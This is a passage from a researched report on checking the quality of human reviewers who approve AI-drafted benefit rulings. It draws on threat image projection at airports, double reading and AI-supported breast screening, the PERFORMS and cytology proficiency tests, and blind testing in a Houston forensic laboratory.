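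Airports use the method to make threats seem less rare and to measure how well screeners find them. There is good evidence that it measures performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 insertions per screener gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, the scores also predicted which screeners would catch testers carrying real prohibited items. Earlier research was less clear, finding a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

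A score is useful only if the insertions are hard enough. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) followed 333 cabin baggage screeners who had already worked with the same set of images for several weeks. Nearly all caught most of the insertions, so the scores barely distinguished the screeners. Even after seven months, the correlation between their scores on odd and even days was only 0.33. For 74 hold baggage screeners, who saw a harder set, it was 0.70 after one month.

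The hold-baggage set consisted of stored images of whole bags, half of them harmless, so it also measured false alarms. Measuring these matters because the screeners differed widely in how readily they raised an alarm. In the cabin-baggage group, individual screeners raised alarms on anywhere from 0% to 19% of bags without an insertion.

Insertions can also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners found 34% unrealistic. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues think detection scores on inserted threats probably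 overstate how well screeners detect real ones. They also warn that screeners may learn to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons.

It is much less clear that projection helps screeners find real threats, because none of these studies compared screeners working with and without it. Chen and Howe's experiments come closest, although their participants were mostly students looking for letters or imitation tumours. They added fake targets to 44% of the images, told participants about them, and gave feedback on them. In the more realistic experiment, participants caught more of the other tumours than pairs of readers working without the fakes. But their false-alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, and *d′* did not improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

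Airports add far fewer threats than that, so any effect on alertness should be smaller. In the studies Caruso and colleagues pooled, each percentage point of difference in prevalence went with a change of 0.054 standard deviations in the criterion. At that rate, raising the error rate from 2% to 3% would undo only about 3% of the average shift. This is a rough estimate because it compares different experiments, but it suggests that an organisation should plant errors mainly to measure its reviewers and teach them about their misses. (Forensic laboratories also slip test cases into normal work, purely for measurement, as a later section describes.)

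### How many errors to plant

Each reviewer on the example team now receives four serious errors among 200 outputs a week, or 2%. Adding two planted errors would raise this to six among 202, or about 3%.

| Planted errors per reviewer per week | Error rate she meets | Extra reading, at ten minutes each | Time to reach 100 scored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 20 minutes | 50 weeks |
| 5 | 4% | 50 minutes | 20 weeks |
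| 18 | 10% | 3 hours | 6 weeks |
| 192 | 50% | 32 hours | 3 days |

Planting enough errors to match the laboratory, where half the outputs contained errors, would nearly double the work. Even if only 18 were planted a week, they would make up about four in five of the errors Ana saw, and she might treat a real one as just another test.

Two a week is a sensible start. After 50 weeks Ana would have 100 scored cases, enough to estimate a catch rate of 70% to within about 9 points. The whole team gets 40 results a week, so it could estimate its overall catch rate to within about 7 points in a month.

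The results could also show whether fatigue is a problem. Over 50 weeks, the team would have about 1,000 planted cases from mornings and 1,000 from afternoons. If the catch rates differed by more than about 4 percentage points, the difference would probably not be due to chance.

Planting errors could improve alertness most for the rarest types. If the team spread its 40 weekly planted cases evenly over the eight error types, the type that now comes up every 12 weeks would reach Ana about once every three weeks. But the mix of planted errors would no longer match live work, so the team would have to weight the results by type to estimate its overall catch rate, and the estimate would be less precise.

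### Running the system safely

The manager should first tell reviewers that planting will happen, roughly how often, what the results are for and who will see them, but not which cases or days are involved. Reviewers would find out at the first planted case anyway, because the system has to reveal each one. Airport screeners know about projection, and Evans and colleagues obtained written consent from their radiologists.

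The safest planted case is a disguised copy of a closed case, because nobody is waiting for the result. Cabin-baggage software alters the image of a real bag, so the screener has to look at the bag again. If a benefits office altered a live draft, the reviewer would have to read it twice, and the altered version might be sent to the claimant.

Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names, dates of birth and identification numbers, and supplied suitable medical histories. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The file for a draft ruling should be just as realistic throughout, including the hearing transcript and the employer's letter. The case should arrive through the usual queue, in the format that the current model produces, with plausible dates for that week. The error should be about as hard to find as those in live work, so an absurd statute number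 in the first line would be too obvious.

The team should also occasionally plant a copy with no error in it. Otherwise a reviewer who recognises a planted case from some detail in the file will know that it contains an error. Planted code is harder to disguise, since developers usually know what their colleagues are working on. A software team may do better to plant bugs in practice sessions than in a program that customers use.

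Ana should see the answer as soon as she approves, flags or refers the case, as in a practice session, and before anything leaves the office. A training system has to reveal the errors reviewers miss as well as the ones they catch. In the radiology experiment, the system revealed that a case was planted only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report, so anyone who missed a cancer did not find out.

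Giving feedback only on planted errors may avoid the problem that Caruso and colleagues found with feedback after every image. They think constant feedback makes people more cautious because it keeps confirming that nothing was there, whereas Ana would hear mostly about errors.

A reviewer might act on a case before submitting a decision, for example by ringing the employer. Any phone number or address in a planted file should therefore lead to the person who runs the system.

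Removing the planted cases afterwards needs two separate safeguards. Each planted case can carry a number from a reserved range that the software for issuing rulings rejects. Someone outside the team can also check that every planted case has been removed before the day's rulings go out. The team would plant 2,000 errors a year and, at a 70% catch rate, approve 600 of them. With only one safeguard, failing once in 1,000 cases, a planted error would be issued about every 20 months. A second safeguard that failed just as rarely, and for unrelated reasons, would make this very unlikely.

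The same person should remove planted cases from the AI system's statistics, because otherwise its error rate will appear 50% higher than it is.

Planting flawed cases also uses up the library. An airport can show a screener the same knife several times in different bags, but a reviewer would remember a repeated ruling too easily. Each reviewer therefore needs 100 flawed cases a year that she has not seen. The 12-week course leaves 60 spare, so experts would have to prepare about 40 more, which would take roughly 40 hours of checking. Reviewers can share the cases if each gets them in a different order and they all agree not to discuss them.

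### Trust, surveillance and lost time

Reviewers may resent their employer testing them while they work. Being open about the tests deals with part of the objection, but how the scores are used matters more. Under EU rules, airport screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise them based on their scores.

A year of planted cases is not enough for that. If Ana catches 70 out of 100 and a colleague catches 80, the 10-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 12 points. Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that a test with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. If reviewers' scores behaved like the screeners', it would take about 170 cases to reach 0.8 and 390 to reach 0.9. At two cases a week, Ana would need 20 months for the first and nearly four years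 for the second, and her skill would probably have changed by then.

Rewards would also encourage reviewers to flag everything that looked like a test. The team should use individual results to choose what each person practises, and report only the combined figures to senior managers.

Reading planted errors takes each reviewer 20 minutes a week, or about 333 hours for the team over 50 weeks. If planting raised the catch rate by one percentage point, the team would catch 40 more real errors in those weeks, at about eight hours per extra catch. An extra catch from the practice course takes a similar amount of time. Planting may not raise the rate by even one point, so a team that mainly wants to know its catch rate could plant errors for only ten weeks a year, including some after a change of model. This would take 67 hours of reading and provide 400 scored cases, enough to estimate the rate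 to within about 5 points. Reviewers might relax in the other weeks, so the manager should not say which ten she has chosen.

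## Having two people read the same output

Planting errors lets a team measure how many it misses, but it doesn't stop real errors from going out. A second reader can stop some of them. *Double reading* means that two people judge the same case, with a rule for settling disagreements. It is standard in European breast screening, where most of the evidence on it comes from.

### How breast screening does it

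In double reading, two people look at each mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The second reader doesn't know the first reader's decision in independent double reading, but does in sequential or informed double reading. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues surveyed 88 readers involved in an international screening trial (*Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*). They found that 69% did independent double reading, 17% saw the first reader's decision and 14% read alone.

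In breast cancer screening, the simplest way to settle a disagreement between two readers is to recall the woman if either reader asks for it. Under a consensus rule, the two readers discuss the case and decide together. Under arbitration, a third reader or a panel decides. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes one British service that sends only disagreements to arbitration and another that sends every case that either reader wanted to recall.

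### How many more cancers two readers find

Double reading is usually reported to find 6% to 15% more cancers than single reading, but the origin of this figure is hard to trace. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, give no reference for it and apply it to double reading without arbitration, which they say increases recalls. Medical Xpress' *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms* (2023) also gives the range without a source, and says that double reading keeps recalls low.

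Two large studies found gains within that range. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist who worked independently raised the number of cancers found in 99,013 screens by 13%, from 616 to 698. Recalls rose from 3.0% to 3.6% of women, with six or seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number of readers on screening outcome* estimates that double reading with consensus raised the detection rate by 7%, which could be due to chance, with only three extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

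The effect of double reading on recalls depends heavily on how disagreements are settled. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, earlier research found that double reading led to more recalls than single reading when there was no consensus or arbitration, and fewer when there was. At the unit Robinson and Johnston studied, staff discussed 815 women in consensus meetings over two years and recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer. The other 503 avoided a recall. Such meetings can also dismiss a correct suspicion. Two studies found that women cleared at consensus later had more *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds, than women whom both readers had cleared from the start.

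### The arithmetic of two readers

Suppose two reviewers on the example team each catch 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, and together they catch 91%. But an error that one reviewer misses is usually harder than average, so the other is more likely to miss it too. If each misses a share *m* of errors and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

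*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*).

A correlation of 0 means the two reviewers miss errors independently, and 1 means they miss exactly the same errors. The table shows what happens if the team double-reads a random 10% of its outputs. That adds 400 readings a week, a full load for two reviewers.

| Correlation of misses | Share the pair catches | Extra errors caught per week | Reading time per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
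| 0 | 91% | 1.7 | 40 hours |
| 0.4 | 83% | 1.0 | 66 hours |
| 0.6 | 78% | 0.7 | 99 hours |
| 0.8 | 74% | 0.3 | 198 hours |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for this team because some errors are beyond its reviewers' knowledge. They catch 90% of the errors visible in the text, 75% of those they could find by checking a source, and 2 of the 16 that require knowledge they lack. Even if two reviewers' misses were independent within each type, both would miss about 14 of the week's 80 errors, including 12 beyond their knowledge, and the overall correlation would be 0.41.

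The correlation between two readers' misses can be higher in breast screening. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* found that one reader caught 64% of cancers and two caught 69%. Two would have caught 87% if their misses were independent, so the correlation is about 0.8. This is partly because many interval cancers, which are found between screenings, didn't show on the earlier image. Even reviewers who know that a cancer has since appeared can see it on that image in only 20% to 25% of cases.

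Double reading at random therefore takes 40 to 66 hours of reading for each extra error caught, compared with seven or eight for the practice course or the medical specialist. The second readers would also wrongly flag 11 to 19 sound outputs a week that the first readers had passed, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

A second reading can still be worth paying for when a miss does great harm or the reading takes little time. In the study of 99,013 screens, readers had to do about 1,200 second readings to find one extra cancer, but a mammogram takes much less time to read than a draft ruling, and a missed cancer can kill. An insurer would not spend a week of someone's time to correct a payment for spoiled food. A benefits office might do so to correct a ruling that could make someone lose her home, but it should try the cheaper measures first.

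### What makes two readers miss the same errors

A second reader who sees the first reader's verdict may repeat the first reader's mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was sometimes a radiologist and sometimes an AI. The second readers caught 88% of the cancers overall, but only 20 of the 52 that the first reader had missed. Their misses correlated with the first reader's at about 0.6. No group read the images without the marks, so the shared misses may have occurred because those cancers were hard for everyone to detect, not because of the marks.

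When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second readers would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI than if it came from a person, mainly because they dismissed the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI (19%, compared with 14% when they didn't know). Hiding the first verdict is still the safer choice for an office, since it takes almost no extra effort.

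A second reader who can't see the first reader's verdict still sees the AI's. Two radiologists reading a mammogram start from an image that nobody has interpreted, whereas two referees start from the same draft and its plausible explanation. If the draft says that a claimant resigned without good cause and never mentions her reduced hours, it steers both referees away from the error. The second referee could instead read the hearing transcript and write down her own answer to the question that decides the claim before she opens the draft. This takes longer, so it suits a small number of important cases.

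Shared training has a similar effect. The medical students who had learned with the same AI tended to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote helped them little. The example team's reviewers all take one course, based on one error library, and will probably share its gaps. Pairing people with different backgrounds helps, as does giving the second reading to whoever knows the subject best. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two of the eight readers, both specialist breast radiologists, found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

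Each reader may also check less carefully because someone else will look. If that lowered both readers' catch rates from 70% to 60%, a pair with a correlation of 0.4 would catch 74% of errors. That is four percentage points more than one reader working alone would catch, for twice the work on those outputs.

The team can estimate the correlation from its planted errors, because different reviewers check the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 30 of the same 100 errors, they should both miss about 9 of them if their misses are independent and about 17 if the correlation is 0.4. Chance could account for much of that difference in a single pair, so the team should average over many pairs. The planted errors also need to include types that reviewers don't know enough to catch, or the estimate will be too low.

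### When AI replaces one of the readers

The best evidence on replacing a second reader comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

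The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. The trial's designers wanted the score to make them more careful with high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. In effect, the radiologists could see from the score when cancer was no longer rare. The AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

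| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The catch rates and interval cancer figures come from the trial's final results, published in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the true difference could lie anywhere between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, not that it was better, although news reports presented the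 result as a reduction. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. They had instructions to recall the women in its highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them.

Other trials have kept one human reader for every image and replaced the second with AI. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That review advises against averaging this result with MASAI's, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

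Replacing a reader with an AI can also create more disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader's verdict with an AI's on past mammograms from about 45,600 British women, and had 22 readers working in pairs arbitrate the cases. Arbitrations rose by 53%. Total reading time still fell by 36% to 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Accuracy was about the same as with two human readers.

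The arbiters also rejected much of what the AI had added. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it later. They often had some reason to, since the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location. But a second reader's correct findings help only if the person who settles the disagreement can recognise them.

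National programmes are moving cautiously. England has not changed its rule, but in November 2026 it launched a £10 million trial that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's health service is only "exploring" the technology. In Sweden, by contrast, many regions have started to introduce AI-supported reading, according to Kristina Lång, the leader of the Swedish trial, quoted in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI.

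The example team could try something similar. If an AI checker read all 4,000 outputs a week with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as a reviewer, it would find 10 to 17 of the 24 errors that reviewers now miss. It would also wrongly flag about 186 sound outputs that reviewers had passed. Settling all these flags at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, or two to three hours for each extra error. That is less time per error than any of the team's other measures takes, provided that the people who settle the flags judge them correctly.

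The checker also has to make different mistakes from the AI that wrote the draft. In the MASAI trial, the AI examined the mammogram itself, not another system's account of it. A checker for draft rulings should likewise work from the transcript and the law. Before relying on the checker, the team should test it on errors that the team's reviewers have missed.

### Choosing cases by risk

MASAI gave a second radiologist only to the women most likely to have cancer. A team without an AI checker can likewise give a second reader only the outputs most likely to contain errors. If the team picks 400 outputs a week with an error rate of 8% instead of 2%, second readers will catch 4 to 7 extra errors, at 10 to 17 hours each. The practice course takes about eight hours per extra error. To match that, the error rate among the chosen outputs would have to be between 10% and 17%.

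The team's own records are the best guide to where errors concentrate. Good candidates for a second reading include drafts that apply a recently changed rule, drafts from the first weeks of a new model, and drafts that the first reviewer approved as "probably sound" rather than "definitely sound". The harm from a mistake should also count, so a refusal of benefits might get a second reading when an approval with the same chance of error doesn't.

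Some risky cases need a specialist rather than a second reviewer with the same background as the first. Of the 14 medical errors that reviewers miss each week, a specialist would find ten, while a second reviewer like this would find fewer than two.

The team should tell second readers roughly how common errors are in the cases they receive, as MASAI did with its risk scores. If one output in 12 is flawed, they have good reason to be more suspicious than usual. About 40 of the 400 readings should still go to outputs chosen at random. Over 50 weeks these would turn up only five to eight errors that the first reviewer missed, but some might be of a kind that nobody had thought risky.

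### Learning from disagreements

Double reading also gives reviewers some of the feedback that ordinary work lacks. A radiologist who clears a mammogram can learn of her mistake when the second reader flags the same image and a biopsy confirms cancer. If both readers miss the cancer, it may appear between screening rounds, and someone can then review the earlier image with them. In a benefits office, a successful appeal can likewise show reviewers what they missed.

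With random double reading of 10% of outputs, each of the 20 reviewers would learn of only three or four missed errors a year, compared with about 54 explained in the 12-week practice course. It makes sense for the whole team to discuss each error found by double reading, but how they discuss it affects whether people will report their colleagues' mistakes.

American radiologists have tried two ways of reviewing each other's readings. In 2002 the American College of Radiology introduced RADPEER, a scored peer review system. When a radiologist reading a new scan looks at the patient's earlier one, she scores the earlier radiologist's interpretation from 1 (agreement) to 4 (strong disagreement). The other way, *peer learning*, doesn't use scores. Radiologists submit instructive mistakes and "great calls", in which someone spotted a subtle finding, and discuss them as a group without naming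 whoever read the scan.

Orenstein's *Peerless Review* explains why many departments switched. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, 99% of RADPEER scores were 1s, although the department knew its radiologists made mistakes more often than the scores implied. Reviewers could skip the cases the computer chose, and often did when a case contained an error. They scored inconsistently and worried about who would see the scores. Some of the scans were years old, and the radiologist who had made the mistake had sometimes left. Reviewers also had an unfair advantage because they had already seen the newer scan.

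Lahey's radiologists reported 64 discrepancies in ten months of RADPEER, and 488 discrepancies plus 396 great calls in ten months of peer learning. Lee, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to Peer Learning*, found a similar change at a hospital network in Philadelphia, from 5 significant discrepancies in a year to 416 submissions. The Philadelphia comparison exaggerates the increase, because 146 of the 416 submissions were great calls and the earlier figure counted only serious discrepancies that a committee had confirmed. Still, 17 of the 22 radiologists surveyed said the new system gave them more opportunity to learn.

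These departments did not measure whether radiologists went on to miss less, and more reports don't prove that they did. There is better evidence that the discussions changed how departments worked. In *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*, the number of improvement projects rose from 5 to 61.

Peer learning can't measure anyone's error rate, because people choose which cases to submit. Lee and colleagues found that radiologists nevertheless feared their managers would use the cases to judge them, until the department head promised not to. The college now plans to combine both approaches in a replacement called RADPEER QI, according to ACR's *RADPEER*. This could revive that fear if people suspect that a case submitted for discussion will affect their scores.

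The example team already measures its catch rate with planted errors, so it can keep scores out of its discussions. Once a month, a trainer could present five or six errors that a second reader caught, without names, along with one or two great calls. For each miss, the group would ask what made it easy to overlook and how a good reviewer could have approved the draft. In a team of 20, a reviewer may recognise her own case, so the trainer should ask her beforehand whether she minds. The cases can then go into the error library, which has few missed errors.

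## Testing proficiency openly and blind

Discussing misses as a group helps reviewers learn, but to find out whether Ana is good enough to approve rulings on her own, a manager needs to see her decisions on cases with known answers. In a *declared test*, Ana knows that she is taking a test. In a *blind test*, a known-answer case reaches her through her normal work and she takes it for a real one. Declared tests are easier to run and let everyone judge the same cases under the same conditions, but people may work more carefully when they know someone is scoring them.

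### PERFORMS, the British test for breast screening

PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) is a declared test for the people who read mammograms in Britain's breast screening programme. It has run for more than 30 years. Over 800 readers take it, and they receive a set of 60 difficult cases twice a year. About 35% of the cases in a typical set show cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in real screening.

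Screening centres around the country supply the cases, and the organisers remove anything that could identify the women screened. Ten radiologists, each with at least 20 years' experience in the programme, help choose the set. According to PERFORMS, experts judge how difficult and suitable each case is. A biopsy has confirmed every cancer, and a normal case qualifies only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was also normal. A benefits office couldn't wait three years to confirm the correct answers for its test, because its AI supplier would have changed the model long before then.

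Readers look at the images on their usual workstations and enter their decisions on a website. When they finish the set, they immediately see the pathology result for each case and the experts' comments on it. Once everyone in the country has finished, each reader gets a report comparing her with her anonymous peers.

The organisers look for *outliers*, whose scores are far below everyone else's, but nobody passes or fails. They take the range of scores covered by the middle half of readers, multiply it by 1.5, and count anyone who scores more than that distance below the bottom of the middle half as an outlier. They tell the outlier and the regional quality assurance office, which may review her work or arrange more training. The National Health Service (NHS) requires readers to take PERFORMS or an equivalent, according to *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme*.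 Services also compare the results with readers' real-life figures every year, as *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* explains.

The test separates beginners from experienced readers, but separating experienced readers from one another is harder. Chen (2016) reports in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* that 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 experienced readers found 86%.

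Readers were recalling more and more healthy women, so in October 2021 the organisers also offered an optional set about features that do not need a recall. In *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*, Chen, James and colleagues (2023) compared the ordinary sets that 317 readers took before and after it, and found a lower recall rate afterwards. The two ordinary sets contained different cases, so the optional set may not fully explain the drop.

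### How well the scores predict real work

Researchers compared the PERFORMS scores of 452 readers in England with their results in real screening from 2013 to 2016. The table shows how closely the two correlated.

| Measure | Correlation between test and real work | Share of the variation in real results that the test accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.179 | 3% |
| Recall rate | 0.146 | 2% |
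| Positive predictive value (share of recalled women who have cancer) | 0.263 | 7% |

With so many readers, these results are unlikely to be due to chance, but all three correlations are weak. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, asked whether the cancers readers miss in real work are related to those they miss in the test. Michalopoulou and colleagues cite that study as further evidence that test scores and real performance are correlated. Some smaller studies of test sets found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 on some measures and none on others.

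The correlations are weak partly because the real-life figures vary by chance. To be in the study, a reader needed at least 4,500 first readings over the three years. Someone with exactly that number would have found about 35 cancers, give or take six by luck alone. That is 1.3 cancers per 1,000 women, nearly as large as the standard deviation among all the readers (1.55). Readers with more cases have steadier figures, but even a perfect test could not closely match results that depend so much on luck. The recall rate may have had the lowest correlation because a needless recall in a test harms no one.

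The comparison of outliers with other readers is more useful to a manager. The 56 readers who had been outliers at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real work, and the others found 7.9. Of the women the outliers recalled, 14% had cancer, compared with 17% for the others. But the two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen outlier would have a lower detection rate than a randomly chosen other reader only about 63% of the time. A low score therefore justifies looking more closely at a reader's work, but is weak grounds for dismissing her.

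A high score can also reflect a readiness to flag. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* covers 41 readers. Those who caught more cancers on test sets tended to improve their real detection rate more (a correlation of 0.688), while those who correctly cleared more healthy cases tended to improve less (−0.528). Some of the improvement may have come from recalling more women for further tests.

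Michalopoulou and colleagues gave a PERFORMS set of 38 cases to 110 readers from six countries. The readers detected an average of 73.6% of the cancers, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Because the set had only 18 cancerous breasts, luck alone would have given equally skilled readers scores with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was nearly 20, which means many of the differences reflected skill.

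That wide spread made the outlier rule very lenient. Three readers counted as outliers because they detected fewer than 19.4% of the cancers, but someone who found 4 of the 18 would not have been flagged. The rule works better among British readers, whose scores are closer together, but it would suit the example team badly. Dong, Chen and Gale (2011), *Early identification of substandard breast screening performers*, drew random groups of 4 to 50 readers from PERFORMS results and found that the cut-off was less precise in smaller groups. With 20 reviewers, one or two unusual scores could move it a long way. A fixed pass mark doesn't have this problem, and it also works if the whole team is weak.

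Only 41% of the readers invited to the six-country study completed the test, mainly because the others lacked time. An employer that wants to test all its reviewers has to make the test compulsory and give them paid time to take it.

### The American test for cervical smears

The United States requires people who examine cervical smears, which are slides of cells that may show cancer or early signs of it, to pass a test. Congress ordered the test in 1988, but only one state had introduced it before it became national in 2005. Each person gets ten slides and two hours. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), anyone who scores below 90% fails, and the laboratory must arrange a retest within 45 days. A second failure leads to remedial training and a 20-slide test. Anyone who fails that test must stop examining smears.

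There are four possible answers: the slide is unusable, healthy, mildly abnormal ("low-grade"), or seriously abnormal or cancerous ("high-grade"). A right answer earns 10 points. The points for a wrong answer depend on the mistake, so two pathologists who each make only one mistake can get quite different results.

| The pathologist's one mistake | Points for that slide | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
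| Calls a high-grade slide low-grade | 5 | 95 | Pass |
| Calls a healthy slide high-grade | 0 | 90 | Pass |
| Calls a low-grade slide healthy | 0 | 90 | Pass |
| Calls a high-grade slide healthy | −5 | 85 | Fail |

Missing one serious abnormality on the cytology proficiency test means automatic failure. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) sets out the objections of several professional bodies. Much of their case concerned the slides. Three pathologists had agreed on the official answers, but their agreement does not show how difficult a slide is. In an earlier workshop, 92% and 94% of participants gave the official answer for two low-grade slides, but only 67% did for a third, so a person given the third slide had a harder test.

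Birdsong and colleagues wanted the organisers to try out every slide on ordinary readers first. In one programme that did this, a slide qualified if at least 90% of readers put it in the right broad group. About 9% of conventional high-grade slides failed the check, as did nearly 18% of those prepared by a newer method. Under the automatic-failure rule, a slide that only just qualified would by itself give a typical reader a 10% chance of failing the whole test.

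The rule is also a poor way to find weak readers, though it is reasonable to want to fail people who miss cancers. The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least one slide for each of the four answers, so a set might contain only one high-grade slide. Someone who misses one serious abnormality in five would pass that slide 80% of the time.

The critics also objected to testing people alone, since in most laboratories a reader can ask a colleague about a doubtful slide. They wanted to test the laboratory as a whole. That would show whether patients get the right result, but it could hide a weak reader who has strong colleagues. A referee who approves rulings alone should take the test alone. If she can normally refer a difficult question to someone else, the test should allow that, and the organisers need a rule for scoring referrals.

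In 2009 the federal agency in charge proposed doubling the test to 20 slides, keeping the 90% pass mark and allowing two missed high-grade slides, according to XIFIN's *Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009). Ending automatic failure for missing a high-grade slide would have mattered more than adding slides. Leaving that rule aside, a reader who classifies 95% of slides correctly fails a ten-slide test 9% of the time and a 20-slide test 8% of the time. A reader who classifies 85% correctly passes the ten-slide test 54% of the time and the 20-slide test 40% of the time. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* confirms that testing is still compulsory.

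### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

American crime laboratories have to test their analysts to keep their accreditation. They usually buy the tests from an outside company, and the analysts know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2021), in *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, point out that such tests often differ from real cases in their paperwork, packaging and type of evidence. Critics also call them too easy. Laboratories choose and pay for the tests, so a company might lose customers if many analysts failed its tests. PERFORMS shows that a test can be difficult even when people know they are taking it, but such a test still doesn't show how carefully they work when they think nobody is scoring them.

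The Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over the city's police laboratory in 2014, had a policy that analysts treat tests like ordinary cases. Its quality director, Lori Wilson, doubted that they could. "When you're being tested you're likely to be hypersensitive," she said in a press release announcing the first blind tests (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

The laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, runs the programme. Its staff make up a case, prepare evidence for which they know the right answer, package it like evidence from a real crime, and send it through the normal workflow. Case managers handle requests from the police, so analysts do not normally deal with whoever submitted the evidence, which makes the tests easier to disguise. The blind tests began in toxicology and spread to five other areas, including drugs,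 firearms and fingerprints. Analysts still take the declared tests.

Between September 2015 and December 2018 the quality division submitted 973 blind cases. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests, though some analysts may have suspected other cases without reporting it. All 901 were completed satisfactorily, but the programme still revealed two things the laboratory needed to improve.

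With no failures in 901 cases, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.33%, because at that rate a run of 901 satisfactory cases would still happen 5% of the time. For any large number of cases *n* without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

The 0.33% figure assumes that the cases can fairly be pooled. Measuring blood alcohol and comparing bullets are different tasks, so hundreds of correct blood tests are weak evidence of the firearms section's accuracy. A section whose 50 cases were all satisfactory could claim only that its failure rate was probably below 6%. The 0.33% figure also depends on whether the quality division made the cases as difficult as real ones, and on what it counted as satisfactory.

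Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, studied 376 prints from 144 blind cases in the fingerprint section. Examiners ran each usable print through a police database that suggests possible matches, then compared the suggestions with the print. They never matched a print to the wrong person, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the right person was in the database.

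The examiners caused very few of those failures. When the database suggested the right person, they overlooked the match only twice. The main problem was the database search, which put the right person among its top ten suggestions for only 41.7% of the prints searched, when the quality of the prints should have allowed about 53%. Blind cases test the whole process, so someone has to find out which part failed before blaming the examiner. If Ana misses a wrong statute in a blind case, the manager should first check whether the office's system had shown her the current law.

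### How to score "inconclusive"

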